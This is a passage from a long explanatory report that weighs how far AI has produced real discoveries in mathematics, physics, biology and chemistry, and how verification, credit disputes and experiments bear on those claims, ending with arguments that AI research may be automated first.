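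The Lean check also supports less than it first seemed to. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check doesn't verify the 166 pages that mathematicians have been trying to understand.

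There is also a dispute over priority. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on Navier–Stokes for about a year with some help from AI agents. OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour about their work. After finishing, it proposed a joint announcement and learned that the two had solved a problem about the forced Euler equations. OpenAI recognises their priority on that problem. Mathematicians also exchanged rumours about where the proof had come from, and Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

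To settle such questions, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who blogs about physics, proposes that anyone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem should publish the prompts, the dates and a description of the system, as experimenters describe their apparatus. His post, collected with *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), argues that this would help assign credit and let other mathematicians copy the method. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, warned in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem before the original researchers have got the most out of it. Mathematicians may respond by no longer sharing promising ideas.

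The Clay institute had not accepted the solution when OpenAI announced it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their own, stronger Navier–Stokes result. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product OpenAI already sells. This method therefore took far less computing power than running 10,000 agents, as was done the month before.

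Computers had checked Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that other results without formal proofs could contain problems.

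The best results were clearly important. One concerned the zeta function, a formula whose zeroes (the inputs for which it gives zero) determine how irregularly prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeroes lie on a single line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeroes only from a region that keeps narrowing, but the manuscript excluded them from a strip of constant width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". This result did not come from the cheap method, however, and people edited the text to make it readable. Another manuscript reduced the number of steps needed to multiply very large matrices, an operation behind much of modern computing, although nobody has yet found a practical use in which the new method is faster.

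Woit, by contrast, called the collection disorganised and accused OpenAI of exploiting a weakness in how mathematicians assign credit. Mathematicians reward people for solving open problems because a solution usually brings new understanding, but a company that solves hundreds at once can collect the credit without providing that understanding.

Lean can't show that a result is new. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing problems. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This reduces the AI's share of the credit but doesn't make the proofs wrong.

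OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the October manuscripts. The group had asked AI companies to provide references, details of the process and formal proofs where possible, and to pay for work on understanding the results. It had also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

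### Proofs that nobody has read in full

The next two results depended on Lean even more. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had never proved it consistent without simplifying approximations. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had done so in a 1,147-page proof. This would solve the first half of another Millennium problem. The proof does not help with the second half, the mass gap, which concerns why the theory has no massless particles.

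OpenAI kept the written proof secret while five outside physicists assessed the result. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the claim in the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the actual problem, but they did not claim to understand the written proof fully. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. He called the proof a very important milestone but did not expect it to change how physicists work. He also guessed that the mass gap was still far off, because there is no similar earlier work for an AI to follow.

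Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the same day as his new Navier–Stokes result. He had worked with Anthropic's Claude, and published only 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code the next day and that every step passed. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

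Few people doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but that was already the case before. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians will need months to find out whether the 17 million lines of code contain either. The code doesn't show which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude. Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

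### A quantum theory of gravity

Some work in theoretical physics is easy to check. In 2026 the physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to calculate how particles scatter in certain simplified theories, to a precision nobody had reached. Staff at Anthropic gave Claude one of these calculations and did little to guide it beyond telling it to keep going. The calculation took $1,000 to $2,000 worth of computing. The physicist Lance Dixon confirmed the answer with techniques he already had. Woit notes that Claude seems to have used known methods.

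A new theory is much harder to assess. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and is affiliated with Stanford, released a preprint that claims to give a quantum description of gravity in empty space. Physicists have sought such a theory for decades. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Physicists usually try to make it quantum by treating gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, but this method gives infinite answers at short distances.

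In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) avoids assuming a fixed background spacetime. He considers the region of spacetime that light can pass through on its way from one event to a later one. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the region's boundary, then applies quantum rules to the quantities that remain free. He reports a finite answer for a process in which a pair of gravitons, the particles of gravity, appears and disappears. He also recovers the accepted formula for the entropy of black holes, and Einstein's equations as an approximation at low energies.

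Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) with GPT-6 Astra, on computing power from OpenAI. On another project, which he had described in October, he chooses the question and the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he considers human judgement necessary, especially where formal tools can't verify a result.

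Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, replied within a day. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that the first step, which uses only Einstein's theory, looks sound. He objects to what follows:

- There are several ways to choose the free quantities, and they probably lead to different quantum theories.
- A theory of gravity must give the same physics whichever coordinates one uses. Oppenheim says that the preprint assumes this as an axiom and does not show that any theory satisfies the axioms.
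- The entropy result does not come from counting the black hole's microscopic states, and it depends on a proof that assumes part of what it sets out to show.
- The argument that Einstein's equations reappear relies on a mathematical object that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

The two physicists contradict each other on the second point, since Chandrasekaran says an appendix shows that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms. If this were a theorem in Lean, a computer could settle the matter, but it isn't, so other specialists have to read the argument.

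Oppenheim also had a swarm of Claude agents compare the preprint with 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory. They judged that it solved one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. This is weaker evidence than his own objections, because he did not check every detail of the agents' work. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory. It also reports that a footnote in the preprint calls one step heuristic, meaning plausible but not proved, and that the theory so far offers nothing to measure.

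Woit called the preprint a publicity stunt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, pointed out that it contains work that would have taken years before AI. Kajuri was praising the speed of the work, not its correctness. Nobody has shown that the theory is right, and the published objections are serious.

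### Research without a score

Some research runs entirely on a computer but has no automatic test of success. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, studied this with Station, a software environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, and publish papers for each other to read. The agents used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

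Du and Chung tested the agents on three recent papers from a leading machine-learning conference, one of which was about whether a program that solves a box-pushing puzzle plans its moves in advance. They gave the agents each paper's question and the necessary experimental materials, but withheld the findings and turned off internet access. Before the runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 smaller discoveries. An AI judge then counted how many of these appeared, with evidence, in the agents' final reports. A human expert who marked reports without knowing which system had written them largely agreed with the judge.

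Station recovered 62.7 per cent of the discoveries on average. OpenAI's Codex, running several agents under a central one, recovered 15.4 per cent, and versions of AI Scientist-v2 recovered 14.4 to 20.6 per cent. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, but the other systems used the same models, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead.

Part of the lead came from two measures meant to stop agents from giving up too early. A supervising agent made the other agents commit to a direction for a fixed period, and every 50 rounds each agent had to consider whether human researchers would find its work important. On the puzzle task, Station recovered 75.8 per cent of the discoveries with both measures and 57.9 per cent without them.

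The agents were better at finding patterns than at explaining them. They found signs of planning inside the puzzle program but missed that it plans both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. They scored lowest, 41.9 per cent, on the task that required them to train the networks they studied. On that task, they often tried to improve the networks' memory when they were supposed to explain how it worked. They also spent a lot of effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting.

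Rediscovery is an easier test than discovery, because people have already found a question that has a good answer. Du and Chung also gave Station two questions with no known answer. Some of its findings closely matched papers that other researchers published after the models' training data ended, and the agents proposed one explanation that Du and Chung consider new. But people had to pick the interesting parts out of the output, and Station ran only once on each question.

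### What a cheap check can do

Easy verification helps in two ways. During the search, a model can use error messages to find where its argument fails, as in Google DeepMind's system. Afterwards, people can discard failed attempts without reading them, so they can use a method that fails most of the time. The second benefit may matter more for the strongest models. OpenAI's agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes before another model wrote it in Lean. They did not need the formal check to find the proof, but it gave other people a reason to take it seriously.

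Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, and AI can now produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can judge their novelty and importance or work out who deserves the credit. A Lean proof may be enough for a company that wants to know whether its model can prove theorems, but mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere still have work to do.

A precise question may matter as much as an easy way to check the answer. The Clay institute published exact statements of its problems, and von Hippel named a specific quantity to calculate. Physicists don't agree on what a theory of quantum gravity has to do, so a program like Lean could check Chandrasekaran's derivations but not whether they answer the right question. Oppenheim proposes three tests for any such theory: it should not depend on the choice of coordinates, it should reduce to general relativity at large scales, and it should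 give the right black-hole entropy by counting microscopic states. If physicists accepted tests like these, they could reject bad theories faster, but they would still need experiments to find out which of the rest describes nature.

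## What has AI discovered in biology, chemistry and materials?

A computer can check a proof in Lean, but someone has to do an experiment to find out whether an enzyme cuts DNA or whether a powder is a new compound, and then work out what the measurements mean. AI has still produced useful results in these sciences. The most influential came from specialised predictors such as AlphaFold. Agents have done more of the research since 2025, but their findings so far are more modest.

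### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict these shapes, using more than 100,000 that biologists had already measured. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that had been measured but not yet published, and many of the predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. The company has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

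Biologists treat each AlphaFold prediction as a hypothesis, because a protein may change shape as it works and its shape often doesn't reveal its function. The method is also hard to copy in other fields because, as Scripps News points out, AlphaFold's strength comes from a narrow, specialised set of data that scientists collected over decades.

Jennifer Doudna shared a Nobel prize for turning CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a tool for editing genes. Her laboratory used AlphaFold2 to look for unknown relatives of a CRISPR enzyme called Cas13. Biologists usually look for relatives by comparing amino acid sequences, but the sequences of distant relatives may have little in common even when their shapes are similar. The team combined the predicted shapes with older software and found previously unknown Cas13 enzymes, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute.

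Doudna's team has also used AI to design an enzyme that doesn't occur in nature. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that the enzyme can bind to DNA and cut it. In both projects, people chose the goal. The enzyme is easy to assess because the team designed it for a particular function and then showed that it performs that function.

### Materials that may not be new

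In 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a model that predicts whether a crystal would be stable or tend to break down into other compounds. The model picked promising candidates, a slower physics calculation checked them, and the results became new training data. Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the candidates were stable at the start of this process and 80 per cent were by the end. The search produced 2.2 million structures, including 381,000 new entries for the Materials Project, a public database.

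Nobody had made most of these crystals. In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling a compound a material before anyone had found a use for it.

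A second project, at an automated laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab, tried to make predicted compounds. Software chose recipes from the scientific literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays and used failures to adjust the next recipe. The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a much more recent Chinese account, gives the result as 36 of 57.

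Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues went through the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Their main objection was that the computer predictions assumed each metal in a compound has its own fixed positions, while in many real compounds two metals share the same positions at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns. The researchers thought about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones with this random arrangement.

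The A-Lab team accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots made compounds and could run 21 experiments a day. The main errors were in interpreting the results, and making more samples with the same software would have repeated them.

### Drugs in clinical trials

Companies have used AI to design drugs for over a decade, and some of these drugs have reached patients. New drugs normally go through small phase 1 trials that test safety, phase 2 trials that look for early signs of benefit, and large phase 3 trials that test whether the drug works. Which drug has got furthest depends on how much of the design AI must have done for a drug to count as AI-designed.

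Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, counts as an AI discovery on a generous definition. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, announced in late 2025 that the pill had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials with well over a thousand patients in total. An American company, Nimbus, found the molecule using software that calculates how tightly a candidate binds to its target. But this software relies heavily on simulated physics, and scientists already knew that the target, a protein called TYK2, was a good one. Many people would therefore say that zasocitinib was designed with computers rather than discovered by AI.

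AI did more of the work on rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate molecules that might block it. Chemists then made and tested the candidates. In 2025, the company published the results of a phase 2 trial in China that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks.

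The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were somewhat more common at the higher doses than with the placebo, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres with the placebo. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 the placebo, so a few unusual patients could have produced much of the difference. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the drug slows the disease.

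Early signs of benefit like these often disappear. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, used it to pick an existing compound as a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. The drug appeared safe in a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, and brain scans showed a possible benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion ended the programme in 2025.

### The hypothesis that took 48 hours

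In early 2025 Google tested Co-Scientist on a question that José Penadés of Imperial College London had already answered but not published.

Penadés studies short stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like particles. He wanted to know how the same stretch could appear in many species of bacteria, since most viruses infect only a few. His team had found that the DNA makes its own shell but attaches it to tails from different viruses. The tail determines which species a particle can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA reach many species. Penadés gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. After 48 hours, it listed several hypotheses, with his team's answer first.

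Newspapers compared the 48 hours with the decade his team had spent on the work. The comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage, because Co-Scientist produced only the hypothesis, while the team had also found the question and run the experiments that supported the answer.

Co-Scientist also had more help from the literature than early reports suggested. Penadés and his colleagues had reported in a 2023 paper that these stretches of DNA make their own shells and steal only the tails of viruses. New Scientist found that Co-Scientist had been able to use this paper. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails come from viruses of different species. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already appeared in print and that the system had put them together.

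Co-Scientist therefore did roughly what Swanson did with fish oil in 1986. It connected published findings, and experiments it had not seen confirmed the connection. This is another counterexample to the claim that language models can't make such connections. But as in the Station tests, people had supplied a question they knew had a good answer.

Other researchers have tested Co-Scientist's suggestions on leukaemia cells and laboratory-grown liver tissue, but good results in such tests are only an early step towards a treatment. Google DeepMind (2026) has since begun offering the system to individual researchers, which should produce evidence from scientists who don't work with the company.

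### Robin and Kosmos

In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced Robin, an AI system made up of agents that search the literature and one that analyses data. Researchers asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain cells behind the retina clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do this. The researchers tested some of these drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the results and suggested more. The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

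Robin also proposed an experiment to find out how the drug works. It analysed the cells' gene activity and pointed to a gene that helps cells remove fats. People carried out all the laboratory work. The results show that ripasudil affects cells in a dish, but not that it helps patients. Eye researchers were already studying ripasudil's class of drugs, so Robin mainly contributed the link to this disease.

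In November 2025 Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released a paper on Kosmos, a more ambitious system. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective. It then works for up to 12 hours, running many analyses and literature searches in parallel and recording the results in a shared summary. On average, it reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code per run. Kosmos does no laboratory work.

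The paper presents seven findings. Three reproduced results that people had already obtained but Kosmos had not seen. For example, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and identified the same main change that scientists had found. The Kosmos team considers the other four new. Experiments support some of these better than others, since Kosmos mostly found patterns in existing data.

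Independent specialists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports.

| Type of statement | Share the specialists judged accurate (%) |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5 |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1 |
| Interpretations that combine several results | 57.9 |
| All statements | 79.4 |

The lowest figure, for interpretations, matters most because a discovery is usually an interpretation. If a report made ten interpretations, about four would be wrong or unsupported, and a scientist would not know which. The scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did as much as they would have done in about six months. That estimate should be weighed against the time needed to check the report, and it comes from people who were collaborating with the company.

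### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic set up a biology laboratory in the spring of 2026 and announced its first result on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists asked Claude agents to search databases of billions of gene sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that makes DNA by copying RNA. Bacteria use some of these enzymes to detect viruses. Most of the sequences in the databases came from microbes and viruses in places such as soil and seawater, and scientists know the function of only a fraction of the genes.

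*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Irish Times, reports that the scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases. The agents wrote their own software to find similar genes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes, while Scripps News reports that they picked out 3,500 enzymes. Both report that the agents ended up with 20 that deserved a closer look. Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months to do this work.

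One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA in jumbo phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and have unusually large genomes. The pattern was beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, with a gene for an unknown protein next to it. The agent filed a report for people to review. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

The pattern attracted attention because scientists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd set of repeats. CRISPR uses short pieces of RNA to find matching DNA, so scientists can aim it at a different gene by changing the RNA. If RNA from the new repeats also guides an enzyme, scientists might be able to reprogram that system the same way. Dario Amodei said Anthropic suspected a new mechanism for editing genes, and shares in several gene-editing companies fell.

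There is some evidence that the repeats have a function. The agents retrieved raw data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages, and found high levels of RNA from the repeats. Anthropic's scientists then ran their own experiments, and the company says the early results suggest the system could be programmable.

However, nobody has shown what the system does in the virus, or that it edits genes. A convincing demonstration of gene editing would show the system changing a chosen piece of DNA, and failing to do so when the enzyme is disabled. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and did not explain the mechanism. Anthropic released the work as a preprint, without peer review. It also published remarks by Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, who said the repeats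 merited further investigation.

Scientists also questioned how much the agents had done by themselves. People had chosen to search among reverse transcriptases, and an agent then picked out this particular enzyme. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author, Peter Yoon, had worked in Doudna's laboratory. These researchers knew that reverse transcriptases were promising and which examples to start from. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw a real change, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

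### Mestre's claim

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team calls them "jumbotrons". ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, filed a patent in 2023 that names him as a co-inventor and covers a number of reverse transcriptases, including his. The team had not published its work in a journal.

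Mestre had also used Claude for years to write code and draft manuscripts. He had given it drafts of his dissertation and a paper about the jumbotrons. His team had analysed the same 2022 experiment as Anthropic's agents, used it to identify the RNA genes beside the enzymes, and shared that work with Claude. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other records that seem to confirm Claude's extensive role in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

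Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system. It said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not read them. It considers Claude's main contribution to be finding the RNA repeats and the protein associated with the enzyme. Mestre says his team had found these more than a year earlier.

There are several possible explanations for the overlap:

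- Claude may have learned about the systems from Mestre's material during training. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre says he can't prove it.
- Anthropic's scientists may have guided the search more closely than the announcement suggests. Mestre now finds this more plausible. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts.
- The agents may have found the same systems independently. Mestre doubts that they could have done so this quickly, since jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences. But he also says that people in the field are all doing much the same things, and according to Amodei a team at Stanford independently described a comparable system.

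The prompts and the agents' logs would help decide between the last two. To test the first, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts.

Mestre's work makes it more likely that the repeats are real, since his team found them by its own methods, but it weakens the claim that they are new. Even if the agents worked independently, several specialists already knew about what they found, and a search of published papers could not have revealed that. Mestre has started to move his projects to other companies' models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate now before giving unpublished results to an AI system, although such systems would need those results to learn what laboratories don't publish.

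### An additive that the model doubted

Chemists can often test an idea faster than biologists can. The Polish start-up Molecule.one has built a laboratory in which robots run thousands of tiny reactions at once. The company's AI system, Maria, turns a research idea into detailed instructions for the robots and analyses the results. In 2026 Molecule.one connected Maria to a general model from OpenAI and later to one from Google.

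The OpenAI project, announced in June, concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to form a bond between a nitrogen atom in one molecule and a carbon atom in another. Many medicines contain such bonds. OpenAI says the reaction has usually given low yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds found in drugs for cancer and infections. The yield is the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product.

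OpenAI's GPT-5.4 suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant. Chemists had used TEMPO with this reaction before, but mainly to study how the reaction works. The robots ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent, and that the share of reactions yielding more than 30 per cent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. TEMPO also reduced a side reaction that destroys one of the ingredients. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand on a larger scale. The yield improved in 11 and more than doubled in eight.

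People had more influence on the work than OpenAI's phrase "near-autonomous" might suggest. Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that chemists set the aim of improving Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. GPT-5.4 then generated and ranked proposals in three phases. After each phase, chemists reviewed the best proposals and steered the model, for example by telling it to keep the same starting compounds but try different conditions. Chemists also made small corrections to the experiments and wrote the paper.

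The model included the additive TEMPO as a way to learn about the reaction, but predicted that it was unlikely to raise the yield. Jastrzębski thinks the model would probably have dropped TEMPO if only a few experiments had been possible. The robots ran about 5,000 in each round, so there was room for an unlikely idea. The result shows the value of running many experiments more than the quality of the model's judgement. Jastrzębski also finds the model's chemical reasoning sometimes unclear or simplistic.

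Four outside chemists judged the result new enough to publish. It is useful to people who make drugs, but it improves an existing reaction and doesn't explain anything chemists had found puzzling.

### Thirty-one days with Gemini

Google and Molecule.one then tried to give the AI a larger role in choosing the research idea. Until then, people had mostly set the goals for automated laboratories. A-Lab had a list of compounds to make, and in 2023 a system at Carnegie Mellon University planned how to make compounds that people had named.

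The new system combined Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. IT之家, which relays a report by TechCrunch, gives the fullest account of what happened:

1. On 2 October 2026, the researchers asked the system for a new research direction. They gave it some guidance, such as to look for valuable new reagents that could make new reactions possible. They also asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same container, because this is cheaper.
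2. Within three days, the system had an idea and a detailed plan. It would join two common building blocks of drugs and remove a single nitrogen atom, leaving a bond between two carbon atoms.
3. On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with two different starting compounds. Chemists adjusted the plan.
4. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the data six days after that. Some of the intermediate products looked promising, but the nitrogen had not come out as planned.
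5. Chemists examined the products and found the cause. Almost all 384 experiments used the same two ingredients, which reacted badly with each other. Neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand.
6. One of the AI's experiments had not used that pair of ingredients, and it had worked. The chemists ran some checks of their own, then asked the system to replace the faulty ingredient and change other conditions. The next round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts.
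7. In the last round, the robots ran seven complete one-pot reactions, and six gave the intended product.

By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting compounds. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says that Gemini and Maria "conceived and validated" the process in 31 days, although the title of the company's preprint calls the discovery "near autonomous". The preprint reports that the AI misread some of the papers it cited. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* says the researchers think such methods still need improvement.

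The failure in the first round is weak evidence that AI plans experiments worse than people do, since experienced chemists had reviewed the plan and missed the problem too. But the AI also failed to find the cause afterwards, even with the data from all 384 experiments. Chemists had to examine the products to learn what had gone wrong, and without them the system might have concluded that its idea was bad. The one successful experiment again suggests that many attempts can make up for a planning error, because a chemist who had tried only a dozen combinations would probably have missed the one that worked.

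Accounts differ on whether the system or the researchers had the central idea, which was to remove the nitrogen atom. IT之家 reports that the system proposed it, while РБК-Україна, a Ukrainian news outlet that cites Molecule.one, says the researchers had set it as the task. This matters for credit because choosing the idea was supposed to distinguish this project from earlier ones. The prompts given to the system would show which account is correct.

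Chemists had already published a method in 2021 for deleting a nitrogen atom from many molecules, although the preprint calls this kind of precise change to a molecule's skeleton a holy grail of organic chemistry. The new process combines the deletion with the joining step in one container. Inc. Russia reports that the process can use a reagent costing less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative.

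The team made 52 compounds, and 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, which *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space. Chemists can't order those 39 from the catalogues, but they can easily make unlisted compounds by changing a small part of a known one. The reaction's breadth is better evidence of its value, since chemists can use the reaction on starting materials they already have.

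So far the experimental support comes from Molecule.one's own robots and chemists, and nobody has tested whether the process is worthwhile at industrial scale. Another laboratory could test the basic claim fairly quickly by following the published procedure. It would be much harder to find out what ARTs do in a virus or whether rentosertib helps patients live longer.

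## Why might AI research be the first field that AI transforms?

Gemini, Maria and the chemists at Molecule.one took 31 days to develop one chemical process, partly because reactions took time to finish. An agent can change how a small language model learns, train it again, and have a result within half an hour. This difference in speed is one reason many people expect AI to transform AI research before other fields.

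Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI companies to automate AI research before most other work (R&D stands for research and development). Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument has five premises:

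- The experiments are code, so an agent can run them without a laboratory.
- Many results come back within minutes or hours as a numerical score.
- Developers can use such scores to train models to do better research.
- AI companies have the data and expertise needed to automate this work.
- They also have the strongest motive to do it.

### How the argument developed

Early versions of the argument were about science as a whole. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021), Karnofsky imagined AI systems that could do all the human work needed to advance science and technology, but he did not say that AI research would come first. He called these systems PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. If they also found cheaper ways to make more systems like themselves, the additional systems would produce more ideas, some of which would lead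 to still more systems.

Two months later, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he described what he saw as the weakest part of his case. AI might do 99 per cent of the work of science and still have to wait for someone to run an experiment or for a regulator to approve it, and that remaining 1 per cent could hold up everything else. He replied that extreme automation might only have to cover a few activities, such as developing better computers, solar panels, robots and space probes. But people would have to build and test all of these in the physical world, so the wait for experiments would remain.

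"We don't need to automate everything—just AI research", wrote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He thought automating robotics and biology could come later. He described an AI researcher's job as reading papers, coming up with ideas, running experiments, interpreting the results and starting again, all of which can be done on a computer. He expected AI to match or exceed the best human researchers at this by the end of 2027.

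Aschenbrenner also pointed out that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple. The residual connection, for example, just adds a layer's input back to its output. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an idea that seems simple afterwards may have been hard to pick out from many equally simple ideas that don't work.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2026, AI policy writer Dean Ball asks readers to assume four things: that AI research consists largely of optimising software, testing training methods and building interfaces; that much of this is software engineering; that models are already quite competent; and that people at AI companies are telling the truth when they say they want to automate research and that AI writes much of their code.

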